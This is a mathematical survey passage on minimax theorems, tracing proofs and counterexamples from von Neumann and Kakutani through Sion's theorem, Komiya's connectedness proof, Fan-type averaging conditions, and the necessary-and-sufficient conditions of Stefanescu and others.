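Von Neumann's 1937 paper on an expanding economy shows why someone might want the condition. As Kjeldsen describes the model, an economy runs several production processes at intensities xᵢ, and goods have prices yⱼ. Process i uses up aᵢⱼ units of good j and produces bᵢⱼ units. Von Neumann looked for a saddle point of the ratio of total income to total costs,

φ(x,y) = Σ bᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ / Σ aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ.

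For fixed prices, φ ≥ c means Σ (bᵢⱼ − c·aᵢⱼ)xᵢyⱼ ≥ 0, which is a linear inequality in x, so these level sets are convex. The ratio need not be concave. Suppose there is one good, and one process turns 1 unit into 3 while another turns 4 units into 4. Their ratios are 3 and 1, which average 2, but running both at equal intensity turns 5 units into 7, a ratio of 1.4.

Von Neumann obtained the saddle point from a fixed-point lemma, which Kakutani simplified in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (1941). Brouwer's theorem says that a continuous map from a compact convex set in Euclidean space to itself has a fixed point. Kakutani let the map assign to each point a nonempty closed convex subset instead of a single point. He required that if pₙ → p, qₙ → q and each qₙ is in the set assigned to pₙ, then q is in the set assigned to p. Some point then belongs to its own assigned set.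 For a game, the map assigns to each pair (x, y) all pairs consisting of a best reply to y and a best reply to x. The best replies to a given strategy form a convex level set of the payoff, and a pair that belongs to its own assigned set is a saddle point. Kakutani's minimax theorem covers jointly continuous payoffs on compact convex sets in Euclidean space.

Nikaido (1954), in *On von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, weakened joint continuity to continuity in each variable separately and allowed infinite-dimensional strategy sets. He gave an example in which a limit of best replies is not a best reply, so Kakutani's argument does not apply. Each player chooses a vector of length at most 1 in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, and the payoff is the inner product of the two vectors. With the weak topology, the strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous in each variable. Let z₁,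 z₂, … be perpendicular vectors of length 1. If player 2 chooses (z₁ + zₙ)/2, player 1's best reply is the vector of length 1 in the same direction, (z₁ + zₙ)/√2. As n grows, zₙ tends weakly to 0, so player 2's choices tend to z₁/2 and player 1's replies tend to z₁/√2. But the best reply to z₁/2 is z₁. The game still has a saddle point, at which both players choose the zero vector.

Nikaido therefore dropped best replies and used Brouwer's theorem directly. Suppose that both strategy sets are compact and take ε > 0.

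1. By compactness, player 1 has a finite list a₁, …, aₛ that contains, for each y, a strategy paying more than U − ε. Player 2 has a finite list b₁, …, bₜ that contains, for each x, a strategy holding the payoff below L + ε.
2. Move each pair (x,y) to a new pair. The new x is an average of the aᵢ, where the weight of aᵢ is proportional to the amount by which f(aᵢ,y) exceeds U − ε, and is zero if it does not. The new y is an average of the bⱼ, weighted by how far f(x,bⱼ) falls short of L + ε.
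3. This movement is continuous because f is continuous in each variable, so by Brouwer's theorem some pair (x̄,ȳ) stays where it is. Then x̄ is an average of strategies that all pay more than U − ε against ȳ, and by quasi-concavity x̄ does too. Likewise, f(x̄,ȳ) < L + ε.

Hence U < L + 2ε for every ε > 0, so the game has a value. Nikaido also showed that each player can secure the value to within ε by playing an average of the listed strategies.

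### Sion's theorem

If the payoff is only semicontinuous, Nikaido's weights can be discontinuous, so Brouwer's theorem no longer applies. Sion wanted a theorem that would unify Nikaido's work with that of Kneser and Fan, but he had neither the continuity needed for a fixed-point theorem nor the convexity needed for a separating-hyperplane argument. In the notation used here, his result is as follows.

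Let X and Y be convex subsets of linear topological spaces, which are vector spaces with a topology that makes addition and scaling continuous. Suppose that X or Y is compact, that f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in x for each y, and that f is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in y for each x. Then

sup_x inf_y f(x,y) = inf_y sup_x f(x,y).

Suppose first that both sets are compact, and that the theorem fails, so that L < c < U for some c.

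1. *Finite covers.* Since c < U, every y has some x that pays more than c against it. For each x, the set of y with f(x,y) > c is open, by lower semicontinuity. These sets cover Y, so finitely many of them do. Player 1 therefore has a finite list A that contains, for each y, a strategy paying more than c. In the same way, player 2 has a finite list B that contains, for each x, a strategy holding the payoff below c.
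2. *Minimal lists.* Let [A] and [B] be the sets of all weighted averages of strategies on the lists. From now on, A only has to deal with the y in [B], and B only with the x in [A]. Strike a strategy from A if the others suffice. This shrinks [A], which can only make the task of B easier, so perhaps B can lose a strategy too. Continue by turns until neither list can lose another.
3. *What minimality gives.* Let B consist of b₀, …, bₙ. Since bᵢ is indispensable, there is some xᵢ in [A] that only bᵢ holds below c, while every other strategy in B lets it earn at least c. Take any average x of x₀, …, xₙ, with weights p₀, …, pₙ. If pᵢ = 0, then x is an average of strategies that all earn at least c against bᵢ, and by quasi-concavity x does as well. But some strategy in B holds x below c. So for every list of weights there is a bᵢ that holds x below c and has pᵢ > 0.
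4. *A common point.* Let Eᵢ be the set of weight lists for which bᵢ holds x below c. It is open, by upper semicontinuity. Step 3 says that every list p belongs to some Eᵢ with pᵢ > 0. By the lemma of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, explained below, the sets E₀, …, Eₙ then have a common point. So there is an x̂ in [A] that every bᵢ holds below c. By quasi-convexity, every y in [B] does so too.
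5. *The contradiction.* With the roles exchanged, the same argument gives a ŷ in [B] against which every x in [A] earns more than c. Then c < f(x̂,ŷ) < c, which is impossible.

When B has two members in the lemma, the payoffs of x₀ and x₁ against b₀ and b₁ are ordered as in Matching Pennies, with c as the dividing line. The weights form a segment, and the open sets E₀ and E₁ cover it, each containing one end. A segment is not the union of two disjoint nonempty open sets, so E₀ and E₁ overlap. Some strategy between x₀ and x₁ therefore loses to both b₀ and b₁. For the same reason, some strategy between b₀ and b₁ loses to both x₀ and x₁, but these two strategies cannot both lose when played against each other.

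For three sets, the weights form a triangle. Assume first that the sets are closed, as in the original 1929 lemma. Cut the triangle into many small ones and label each corner p with some i such that p is in Eᵢ and pᵢ > 0. By Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result, at least one small triangle has all three labels. As the subdivision gets finer, such triangles accumulate at some point, which is in all three sets because they are closed. The same reasoning works in higher dimensions. Sion handles open sets by using compactness to replace them with slightly smaller closed ones. According to Frenk and Kassay, the lemma is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, so Sion's proof does not avoid fixed points entirely.

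We now remove one of the two compactness conditions. Suppose that only Y is compact and that L < c < U. Step 1 still gives player 1 a finite list A. We confine him to [A], which is compact because it is a continuous image of a set of weights. His best guarantee is still below c, since he has fewer strategies than before, and the upper value is still above c, since [A] contains the list. But both strategy sets in the confined game are compact, so it has a value, a contradiction.

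### A proof from connectedness

Simons reports that mathematicians believed for some time that proving Sion's theorem required Brouwer's theorem or an equivalent lemma. Alain Ghouila-Houri proved it in 1966 using a combinatorial property of convex sets in finite dimensions instead. Komiya's *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (1988) uses only the fact that a convex set cannot be split into two disjoint nonempty closed parts.

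The main step resembles the one in Fan's proof. If Y is compact and, against every y, at least one of x₁ and x₂ gives a payoff above c, then a single x on the segment between them gives a payoff above c against every y.

Since Y is compact, the larger of f(x₁,y) and f(x₂,y) has a minimum over y, and this minimum exceeds c. Choose d strictly between c and this minimum. For each x on the segment, let D(x) be the set of player 2's replies that hold the payoff to d or less. The sets D(x₁) and D(x₂) are closed and disjoint. Suppose the claim is false. Then for every x on the segment, player 2 has a reply that holds the payoff to c or less.

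- By quasi-concavity, a reply that holds x to d also holds x₁ or x₂ to d. So D(x) lies in the union of D(x₁) and D(x₂).
- By quasi-convexity, D(x) is convex, so it lies entirely in one of them. Call x left if D(x) lies in D(x₁), and right if it lies in D(x₂).
- Take a reply y that holds x to c or less. By upper semicontinuity, the same y holds all nearby points of the segment below d. So y is in D(x) and also in D(x′) for every x′ near x, which means that x′ is on the same side as x.

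The left points and the right points therefore form two disjoint open sets that cover the segment. Both sets are nonempty, since x₁ is left and x₂ is right. This is impossible because the segment is connected.

An induction like Fan's extends this from two strategies to any finite list, and compactness then gives the theorem.

Frenk and Kassay use a variant of this argument, which they trace to István Joó, and most of it does not require compactness. M is the most that player 1 can secure by announcing a finite list and choosing from it once he knows y. For a quasi-concave-convex payoff that is semicontinuous as in Sion's theorem, they show that L = M on any convex strategy sets. Such a game therefore has a value exactly when M = U, which is also true of concave-convexlike games. Frenk and Kassay remark that the argument uses only two properties of convex sets, that their intersections are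 convex and that they are connected. Wu (1959) had already proved a minimax theorem with connectedness in place of convexity.

### One jump in the wrong direction

For concave-convexlike payoffs, L = M holds without any topology. For quasi-concave-convex payoffs it depends on semicontinuity, as an example of Sion's shows. Both players choose numbers in [0,1], and the payoffs are these:

| | y = 0 | 0 < y < 1 | y = 1 |
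|---|---|---|---|
| **x < 1/2** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **x ≥ 1/2** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 2 can answer every x with a y that makes the payoff 0, so L = 0, and player 1 can answer every y with an x that makes the payoff 1, so U = 1.

The payoff satisfies every condition of Sion's theorem except upper semicontinuity in x, which fails only at y = 1. Player 1 earns 1 for x in [1/2,1] against y = 0, for x in [0,1/2) against y = 1, and for all x in [0,1] against any other y, and earns 0 otherwise, so the payoff is quasi-concave in x. For each x, the payoff is 0 at exactly one y, so it is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in y. It is upper semicontinuous in x for every y < 1, but at y = 1 it equals 1 for every x below 1/2 and drops to 0 at x = 1/2.

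This is Matching Pennies in another form. Player 2 has no reason to choose a number strictly between 0 and 1, since she then always pays 1. Player 1's choice matters only through the half of the interval in which it lies. The game therefore reduces to a two-by-two table with 0 on one diagonal and 1 on the other. In Komiya's proof, the points below 1/2 are left and the others are right, and the switch from left to right can happen at 1/2 because the payoff jumps there. If Player 1 lists 0 and 1, one of them is sure to win, so M = 1 and the whole gap lies between L and M.

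The gap closes if player 1 earns 1 instead of 0 at x = 1/2, y = 1. The payoff is then upper semicontinuous in x, and x = 1/2 wins against every y, so the value is 1. By the theorem of Perchet and Vigeral, a bounded payoff that is concave in x and convex in y has a value on these strategy sets even without semicontinuity. A quasi-concave function, unlike a concave one, can jump anywhere in the interval.

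### Neither condition includes the other

Let f(x,y) = exp(xy) on [−1,1] × [−1,1], which is continuous. For fixed y, f is increasing, decreasing or constant in x, and the same holds with x and y exchanged, so f is quasi-concave in x and quasi-convex in y. Since f(x,0) = f(0,y) = 1 for all x and y, (0,0) is a saddle point with value 1.

The payoff is not concavelike in x. Take x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 with equal weights. The average payoff is (e^y + e^(−y))/2, which is about 1.54 at both y = 1 and y = −1. To do as well at both points, a single x₀ would need exp(x₀) ≥ 1.54, hence x₀ ≥ 0.43, and also exp(−x₀) ≥ 1.54, hence x₀ ≤ −0.43. Fan's theorem therefore does not apply to this game, although it covers the game with payoff xy, which has the same saddle point and ranks all outcomes in the same order. It also covers the earlier payoff (xy)³, because relabelling the strategies turns (xy)³ back into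 xy, but no relabelling turns exp(xy) into xy.

The coin toss between 1 and −1 earns exactly 1 on average against y = 0 and more than 1 against every other y, so it is never worse than the optimal strategy x = 0 and usually better. If the payoff were concavelike, some pure strategy would do at least as well as the coin toss against every y. The coin toss still guarantees only 1, the same as x = 0, because in a game with a saddle point, player 2's optimal strategy limits mixed strategies to the value too. Frenk and Kassay's general conditions for a value in pure strategies require, roughly, that mixing improve neither player's guarantee. They left open whether one can check this directly for the payoffs in Sion's theorem and so derive the theorem.

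In exp(xy) the condition fails for player 1. Nikaido gave an example in which it fails for player 2,

f(x,y) = −x²/((x − y)² + 1) on [−1,1] × [−1,1].

This payoff is quasi-concave-convex, but no single y keeps it as low against every x as a coin toss between 1 and −1 does. To match the coin toss, y would have to be at least 0.18 against x = 1 and at most −0.18 against x = −1. There is still a saddle point, because the payoff is never positive and is always 0 when player 1 chooses x = 0.

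For the converse, let f(x,y) = y·sin(x), where player 1 chooses x in [−π,π] and player 2 chooses y in [−1,1]. The payoff is linear in y, so it is convexlike in y. It is also concavelike in x. Since sine takes every value from −1 to 1 on [−π,π], for any x₁, x₂ and λ in [0,1] there is an x₀ with sin(x₀) = λsin(x₁) + (1 − λ)sin(x₂), and x₀ earns the weighted average of their payoffs against every y. But the payoff is not quasi-concave in x, because against y = 1 both x = −π and x = 0 earn 0, while their midpoint −π/2 earns −1. So Fan's theorem applies to this game but Sion's does not. Relabelling each x by its sine turns the game into the one with payoff xy on [−1,1] × [−1,1].

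Relabelling the strategies therefore preserves Fan's condition, and applying an increasing function to the payoffs preserves Sion's. A finite set with more than one point is not convex, so Sion's theorem does not apply directly to a finite payoff table, but it covers the mixed extension.

### Optimal strategies

As with Fan's theorem, player 2 has an optimal strategy if Y is compact, and player 1 has one too if X is also compact. A pure-strategy equilibrium therefore exists when X and Y are convex and compact and the payoff is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in x, and quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in y.

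The proof needs less than compactness. Frenk and Kassay point out that it is enough for player 1 to have a finite list of strategies such that, for every r, the replies that keep the payoff at r or less against every strategy on the list form a compact set. For example, let both players choose any real number, and let the payoff to player 1 be y² − x² + xy. If player 1 plays x = 0, the payoff is y², so only a bounded interval of replies keeps it at r or less. If player 2 plays y = 0, the payoff is −x², which falls as x moves away from 0. The game has a value and a pure equilibrium at (0,0), although neither strategy set is compact. With payoff x + y, no finite list meets the condition, because player 2 can always lower the payoff by choosing a smaller number.

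Quasi-concavity also makes player 1's set of optimal strategies convex, so any average of two optimal strategies is optimal. The set consists of the strategies that earn at least the value v against every y, which makes it an intersection of convex level sets. Fan's condition does not imply convexity. In the game with payoff y·sin(x), the value is 0 and player 1's only optimal strategies are −π, 0 and π.

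## Why concave-convexlike structure is not necessary

Many games that violate Fan's conditions still have a value, and even a pure equilibrium. One example is Matching Pennies where each player may also choose not to play, in which case nobody pays. If heads is 1, tails is −1 and not playing is 0, the payoff is xy on {−1, 0, 1} × {−1, 0, 1}.

| | y = −1 | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x = −1** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
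| **x = 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x = 1** | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If either player declines to play, the payoff is 0 whatever the other does, so (0, 0) is a saddle point.

The payoff is not concavelike in x. Mixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 with equal weights gives an average payoff of y/2, which is 1/2 against y = 1 and −1/2 against y = −1. A single strategy x₀ that does at least as well against both must satisfy x₀ ≥ 1/2 and −x₀ ≥ −1/2, so x₀ = 1/2, which is not available to player 1. The payoff is not convexlike in y either. Mixing y = 1 and y = 0 with equal weights gives an average payoff of x/2, and only y₀ = 1/2, which is not available to player 2, would keep the payoff at or below x/2 against both x = 1 and x = −1.

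Finite games commonly have a saddle point without being concave-convexlike, because a finite game is concave-convexlike only if both players have dominant strategies. Four different payoffs in a 2×2 table can be ranked in 24 ways. Eight rankings give no saddle point, eight give both players a dominant strategy, and the remaining eight give a saddle point but only one player a dominant strategy. For example, the table with rows 1, 2 and 0, 3 has its saddle point at the 1. The left column is always better for player 2, but player 1's better row depends on player 2's column.

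Matching Pennies with visible moves also has a pure equilibrium without being concave-convexlike. If player 1 shows his coin first, "opposite side" is a dominant strategy for player 2, so the payoff is convexlike in y. It is not concavelike in x, because a coin toss between heads and tails averages 0 against both "always heads" and "always tails", while each side of the coin earns −1 against one of them. Two-move games are almost never concavelike in x, although they all have a value. Player 2's plan can respond to each x separately, so the condition would require the worst payoff from one of player 1's strategies to be at least as high as the best payoff from another.

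### What a saddle point depends on

A point (x*, y*) is a saddle point of f if f(x, y*) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x*, y) for all x and y. These inequalities only compare payoffs with each other, so f and φ(f) have the same saddle points for any strictly increasing function φ. The concavelike condition instead compares payoffs with averages of payoffs, and φ need not preserve averages. For example, xy is concave-convexlike on [−1,1] × [−1,1] and exp(xy) is not, although (0, 0) is a saddle point of both.

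Whether an entry in a payoff table is a saddle point depends only on the payoffs in its row and column. In a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, that is 199 payoffs. The other 9,801 can be any numbers, whereas Fan's condition restricts all of them. Any game can be given a saddle point by letting each player opt out, with a payoff of 0 if either does. Even the larger-number game, which has no value in mixed strategies, then has a pure equilibrium. A necessary condition for an equilibrium therefore can't restrict the payoffs between strategies that the players have no reason to use.

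In *Minimax theorems and saddling transformations* (1990), G. H. Greco studied changes of the payoff function that preserve saddle points and values, and used them to generalise Sion's theorem. Greco and Horvath make a simple change of this kind in *A Topological Minimax Theorem* (2002), raising every payoff below L to L. This changes neither the lower value nor the upper value, so the new game has a value exactly when the old one does. A minimax theorem therefore only has to restrict the payoff at levels above L.

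### Pure and mixed guarantees

A necessary and sufficient condition comes from comparing what the players can guarantee with and without randomising. Let f be bounded, and let the players mix finitely many pure strategies. Write Lₘ for the supremum of the expected payoffs that player 1 can guarantee by mixing, and Uₘ for the infimum of the caps that player 2 can impose by mixing. Then

L ≤ Lₘ ≤ Uₘ ≤ U.

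The first inequality holds because a pure strategy of player 1 is also a mixed one, and whatever payoff it guarantees against player 2's pure strategies it also guarantees against mixed ones. The last holds for the same reason with the roles exchanged. The middle one is the usual inequality between lower and upper values.

The four numbers are all equal if and only if L = U. A game therefore has a value in pure strategies exactly when it has a value in mixed strategies and mixing improves neither player's best guarantee. The gap U − L is the sum of the three gaps between consecutive numbers, any of which can be positive.

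| Game | L | Lₘ | Uₘ | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (x − y)² on the unit square | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Larger-number game, payoffs 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Game of Sion and Wolfe | 0 | 1/3 | 3/7 | 1 |
| xy on {−1, 0, 1} × {−1, 0, 1} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three gaps are positive in the game of Sion and Wolfe. With pure strategies, player 1 can guarantee 0 by choosing 1, but loses with any smaller number if player 2 chooses a slightly larger one. Player 2 cannot keep the payoff below 1, because player 1 gets 1 against any y < 1 by choosing 1, and against y = 1 by choosing 0.

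Frenk, Kas and Kassay (2007), in *On Linear Programming Duality and Necessary and Sufficient Conditions in Minimax Theory*, give a game in which both players gain by mixing. Player 1 chooses x in [0,1], and player 2 chooses whether the payoff to player 1 is x² or (1 − x)². This gives L = 1/4, Lₘ = Uₘ = 1/2 and U = 1. If player 2 can also choose a constant payoff of 1/2, U falls to 1/2 and the other three values stay the same. Player 2 then gains nothing by mixing, but player 1 still gains.

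The criterion also holds for wider classes of mixed strategies, provided that the expected payoffs exist, but the sizes of the gaps may change. In another of the paper's examples, player 2 hides at a point of [0,1], and player 1 names an infinite sequence of numbers that converges to 0. He wins 1 if the sequence contains her point, and 0 otherwise. If she mixes finitely many points, he can name them all, so Uₘ = 1. If he mixes finitely many sequences, she can hide at a point that none of them contains, so Lₘ = 0. But if she may draw her point uniformly from the whole interval, any sequence he names contains it with probability 0, so she can limit his expected payoff to 0.

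### Fan's premises one by one

The best payoff M that player 1 can secure by announcing a finite list and choosing from it after player 2 has replied fits into a similar chain. If player 2 may reply to the list with a mixed strategy, he can secure only Lₘ. This follows from a theorem of Abraham Wald, for which Frenk and colleagues give a proof by linear programming: for any finite list, player 1's best mixture guarantees as much as the list secures against a player 2 who mixes. If she has to reply with a pure strategy he may do better, so

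L ≤ Lₘ ≤ M ≤ U.

Each premise of Fan's theorem closes one of these gaps:

- If f is concavelike in x, then L = Lₘ, because some pure strategy does as well as any given mixture.
- If f is convexlike in y, then Lₘ = M, because player 2 has no need to mix against a list.
- If Y is compact and f is lower semicontinuous in y, then M = U.

A value requires only the three equalities, which concern the best guarantees, whereas the concavelike condition restricts every mixture against every reply. In the opening example, for each pure strategy there is a reply against which the mixture of x = 1 and x = 0 does better, but this mixture guarantees only −1/2.

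### Concavity of the guarantee

Stefanescu objected to Fan's condition on these grounds. In Stefanescu (2001), in *Alternative and Minimax Theorems beyond Vector Spaces*, he calls it "strong and rather unrealistic", because players generally do better with mixed strategies than with pure ones. His alternative requires only that no mixture of two strategies guarantee more than L:

inf_y [tf(x₁,y) + (1 − t)f(x₂,y)] ≤ L for all x₁ and x₂ and all t between 0 and 1.

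Every game with a value satisfies this inequality. Against any y, the mixture's payoff is at most sup_x f(x,y), so its guaranteed payoff is at most U, which equals L.

*A Theorem of the Alternative and a Two-Function Minimax Theorem* (Stefanescu, 2004) extends the condition to mixtures of any finite number of strategies, which makes it equivalent to L = Lₘ. Bachir notes that the condition's present name comes from Ruiz Galán. In this terminology, f is supinf-concave in x if L = Lₘ, and infsup-convex in y if Uₘ = U. A bounded game therefore has a value in pure strategies exactly when its payoff has both properties and the game has a value in mixed strategies. *An Intrinsic Notion of Convexity for Minimax* (Ruiz Galán, 2014) describes the resulting extension of Fan's theorem as "sharp in a sense".

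One of Stefanescu's examples is equivalent to a game in which each player names a nonzero integer, and player 2 pays 1/(mn) if player 1 names m and she names n. Whatever m is, she can reply with 1 or −1 and win 1/|m|. Player 1 can make this loss as small as he likes by naming a large number, so L = 0, and by the same reasoning U = 0.

The payoff is neither concavelike nor convexlike. A coin toss between m = 1 and m = −1 earns 0 on average against every n, but any single integer loses against either n = 1 or n = −1. Mixing does not raise player 1's best guarantee above 0, but it lets him attain 0, which no pure strategy does. The game therefore has a value but no pure equilibrium. Stefanescu's 2001 paper treats the equality of L and U as equivalent to the existence of a pure equilibrium, but this equivalence does not hold in general.

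A condition that concerns only the best guarantee may hold for a game but fail when some strategies are removed. Suppose player 1 has a strategy that always gives the highest possible payoff. Then no mixture can lower player 2's cap, so the payoff is infsup-convex in y, whatever the payoffs from player 1's other strategies. Proofs that start from finite lists of strategies also need the condition for lists without this strategy. In the 2004 paper, Stefanescu therefore requires that, for every finite list of player 1's strategies or mixtures of them, player 2 gain nothing by mixing two of her own. Together with L = Lₘ, this gives L = M. A compactness condition then gives the value.

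### Averages with fewer weights

Other mathematicians kept Fan's topological premises and weakened his averaging condition. Simons lists these successive weakenings in his survey. In each of these theorems, Y is compact, f is lower semicontinuous in y, and X can be any set.

Heinz König showed in 1968 that the weight λ = 1/2 is enough. For any x₁ and x₂, player 1 needs a strategy that does at least as well as a fair coin toss between them, and player 2 needs the same for her strategies. Repeating this gives weights of 1/4, 3/8 and so on, which can approximate any other weight arbitrarily closely.

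For player 2 this is not a real weakening. Since Y is compact and f is lower semicontinuous in y, the property for the weight 1/2 implies it for every weight, as Stefanescu notes. For player 1, whose strategy set has no topology, it is. Suppose that he must choose a number of the form k/2ⁿ between 0 and 1, that player 2 chooses any y in [0,1], and that the payoff is

f(x,y) = 2x(1 − y) + y(1 − x).

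König's condition holds because the midpoint of two numbers of this form is also of this form. Fan's condition fails. If player 1 mixes x = 1 and x = 0 with weights 1/3 and 2/3, he earns 2/3 against both y = 0 and y = 1. The only number that does as well is x = 1/3, which is not of this form. The value is 2/3, which player 1 can approach but not attain with a pure strategy.

Michael Neumann proved in 1977 that one fixed weight for each player is enough, and that each weight can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. If player 1 must choose a number of the form k/3ⁿ in the same game, Neumann's theorem applies but König's does not, because player 1 can imitate mixtures with weights 1/3 and 2/3 but not a fair coin toss between 0 and 1.

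In 1985, Irle replaced weighted averages with more general averaging functions. An averaging function is a continuous function of two numbers that never decreases when either number rises. It returns the common value if the numbers are equal and a value strictly between them if they differ. Given such a function, for any x₁ and x₂, player 1 must have a strategy that earns at least the resulting average of f(x₁,y) and f(x₂,y) against every y. Player 2 must satisfy the corresponding condition.

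The geometric mean is an averaging function for positive payoffs such as exp(xy). With exp(xy), the midpoint of x₁ and x₂ earns exactly the geometric mean of their payoffs against every y, so Irle's theorem applies although Fan's does not. In general, a continuous and strictly increasing transformation of the payoffs only replaces one averaging function with another, so Irle's condition avoids the main weakness of Fan's.

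A theorem that Simons proved in 1990 uses no averaging function at all. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that, for any x₁ and x₂, player 1 has a strategy x₃ that meets two requirements:

- it earns at least the smaller of f(x₁,y) and f(x₂,y) against every y;
- wherever these two payoffs differ by ε or more, it beats the smaller one by at least δ.

The condition for player 2 is the mirror image. Without δ the condition would be trivial, since x₃ = x₁ always meets the first requirement. Matching Pennies fails the condition because heads and tails earn different payoffs against each side of the coin, so x₃ would have to earn more than −1 against both, and neither heads nor tails does.

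All of these conditions fail for xy on {−1, 0, 1} × {−1, 0, 1}. The strategies x = 1 and x = 0 earn 1 and 0 against y = 1, and −1 and 0 against y = −1. A strategy that is strictly better than the worse of the two in both cases would have to be strictly between 0 and 1, and the set contains no such strategy.

### Connected level sets

Komiya's proof of Sion's theorem uses convexity mostly through the fact that convex sets are connected. Wu's 1959 theorem was the first to assume connectedness instead of convexity, but it did not include Sion's theorem. Hoang Tuy's theorem of 1974 includes both, and Tuy (2004), in *Minimax Theorems Revisited*, gives a refined version. In the notation used here, its main conditions are:

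- Any two of player 1's strategies are the ends of a continuous path on which, against every y, the payoff never falls and then rises again.
- For any finite list of player 1's strategies and any level c slightly above L, the replies that hold the whole list to c or less form a closed and connected set.

If Y is compact, it is enough to add that the payoff is upper semicontinuous along the paths for every y, or lower semicontinuous along them for every y. Sion's theorem therefore remains true if its upper semicontinuity in x is replaced by lower semicontinuity in x. Sion's own counterexample is consistent with this because its payoff violates upper semicontinuity in x at y = 1 and lower semicontinuity in x at y = 0, where it jumps up to 1 at x = 1/2.

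König replaced the paths by a second condition on level sets. Simons gives several variants of the theorem. In one of them, X and Y are connected, Y is compact, and f is semicontinuous in each variable as in Sion's theorem. For every level c above L,

- the x that earn more than c against all members of V form a connected set, for every nonempty set V of player 2's strategies;
- the y that hold every member of W to c or less form a connected set, for every nonempty finite set W of player 1's strategies.

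The game has a value if two conditions hold. The first allows infinite sets and the second only finite ones. König found a game showing that finite sets on both sides are not enough.

The theorem covers the payoff exp(y·sin(x)), with x in [−π,π] and y in [−1,1], but Fan's and Sion's theorems do not. Fan's does not apply because the payoff is not concavelike in x, for the same reason as exp(xy). Sion's does not apply because the payoff is not quasi-concave in x, since x = −π and x = 0 both give 1 against y = 1, but their midpoint gives only 1/e. König's conditions hold because they concern only levels above L = 1. If c > 1 and V contains only positive y, the x that give more than c against every y in V form an interval between 0 and π, or the empty set. If V contains only negative y, the same is true with an interval between −π and 0. For any other V the set is empty. The corresponding sets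 for player 2 are all intervals. The value of the game is 1.

Greco and Horvath point out that König's original statement needs the added assumption that X is connected, and that the theorem also holds if Y is connected instead. Matching Pennies shows why X or Y must be connected. At every level between −1 and 1, all the level sets in König's conditions contain at most one strategy, so they are connected, but each player's strategy set consists of two separate points, so neither X nor Y is connected.

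Greco and Horvath also replace upper semicontinuity in x with a weaker condition. For any x̄ and every x close enough to it, player 2's good replies to x must lie in a connected set where every reply is nearly as good against x or against x̄, and at least one is nearly as good against x̄. Under their other assumptions, and once payoffs below L are raised to L, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a value. Sion's counterexample violates it at x̄ = 1/2. The only good reply to x̄ is y = 1, but the only good reply to x just below 1/2 is y = 0, and no connected set of good replies contains both.

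Some theorems mix the two approaches. In a 1972 theorem of Frode Terkelsen, player 1 satisfies König's averaging condition with weight 1/2, and player 2 has connected level sets. *A Flexible Minimax Theorem* (Simons, 1994) unified theorems of both kinds under a common principle. Let D(x) be the set of replies that hold x to a given level above L, and say that x joins x₁ and x₂ if D(x) lies in the union of D(x₁) and D(x₂) and meets both. Suppose that every pair x₁, x₂ is joined by some x, and that D(x₁) and D(x₂) overlap whenever x₁ and x₂ are joined. Then player 2 has a reply that is good against both. If this remains true when she is restricted to replies that are good against a finite list, then by induction she has a reply that is good against any finite list, and by compactness one that is good against all of X. Simons calls the proof "certainly not profound" and says that the real work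 is verifying the conditions in each case.

### A payoff with several dips

Thieu and Yen (2025), in *Minimax Theorems for Possibly Nonconvex Functions*, prove that a saddle point exists for a class of payoffs that need not be convex or quasi-convex for the minimising player. Let X be a nonempty closed convex set in n-dimensional space, and let player 2 choose any point y of that space. The payoff is

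f(x,y) = J(x + y) − (K/2)|x|²,

where J is a differentiable function that tends to infinity far from the origin. Its gradient changes by at most K times the distance between two points. The function J can rise and fall many times.

The proof finds the saddle point directly.

1. J has a minimum at some point z. Whatever x is, player 2 can reply with y = z − x, which reduces J(x + y) to J(z). Player 1's guarantee from x is therefore J(z) − (K/2)|x|², and his best choice is the point x* of X closest to the origin.
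2. Let y* = z − x*. This is a best reply to x*.
3. For fixed y, the payoff is concave in x, because subtracting (K/2)|x|² outweighs any upward curvature of J.
4. At x*, the gradient of f(x,y*) with respect to x is −Kx*, since the gradient of J is zero at z. This vector points from x* towards the origin (or is zero). Because x* is the closest point of X to the origin, no direction into X has a positive component along it. A concave function that does not rise in any available direction is at its maximum, so x* is a best reply to y*.

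Hence (x*, y*) is a saddle point. Biagio Ricceri had asked for a function J and a convex set for which the upper value is strictly larger than the lower value. The theorem shows that no such pair exists.

In their example, both players choose any real number, K = 2, and J consists of three pieces:

- J(t) = (t + π)² − (t + π) for t ≤ −π,
- J(t) = sin(t) for −π < t < π,
- J(t) = (t − π)² − (t − π) for t ≥ π.

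The function J falls to −1 at t = −π/2, rises to 1 at t = π/2, falls again to −1/4 at t = π + 1/2, and then rises without limit. The payoff J(x + y) − x² has exactly one saddle point, at x = 0 and y = −π/2, and the value of the game is −1.

This payoff is not quasi-convex in y, because J(0, y) is 0 at y = 0 and y = π but 1 at y = π/2. It is not convexlike in y either. If it were, player 2 would have a single y that does at least as well as a coin toss between 0 and π against every x. That y would have to be at most π/2 to do so against very large positive x, and at least π/2 against very large negative x. But y = π/2 gives 1 against x = 0, where the coin toss gives 0. Neither strategy set is compact. The game still has an equilibrium because player 2 can cancel any change in x and always reach the minimum of J.

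### Exact conditions and usable conditions

None of the sufficient conditions covers every game with a value, and exact conditions tend to be hard to use. Checking directly that L = Lₘ and Uₘ = U requires knowing L and U, which already determine whether the game has a value.

Sebestyén (1990), in *A General Saddle Point Theorem and Its Applications*, shows that a game has a saddle point if and only if there is a nonempty set K of strategy pairs that satisfies two inequalities about averages and a form of compactness. To prove that the condition is necessary, Sebestyén takes K to contain only the saddle point. The theorem is therefore useful only if one can find a suitable K without knowing the saddle point. For concave-convex payoffs on compact convex sets, with suitable continuity, K can be the set of all strategy pairs.

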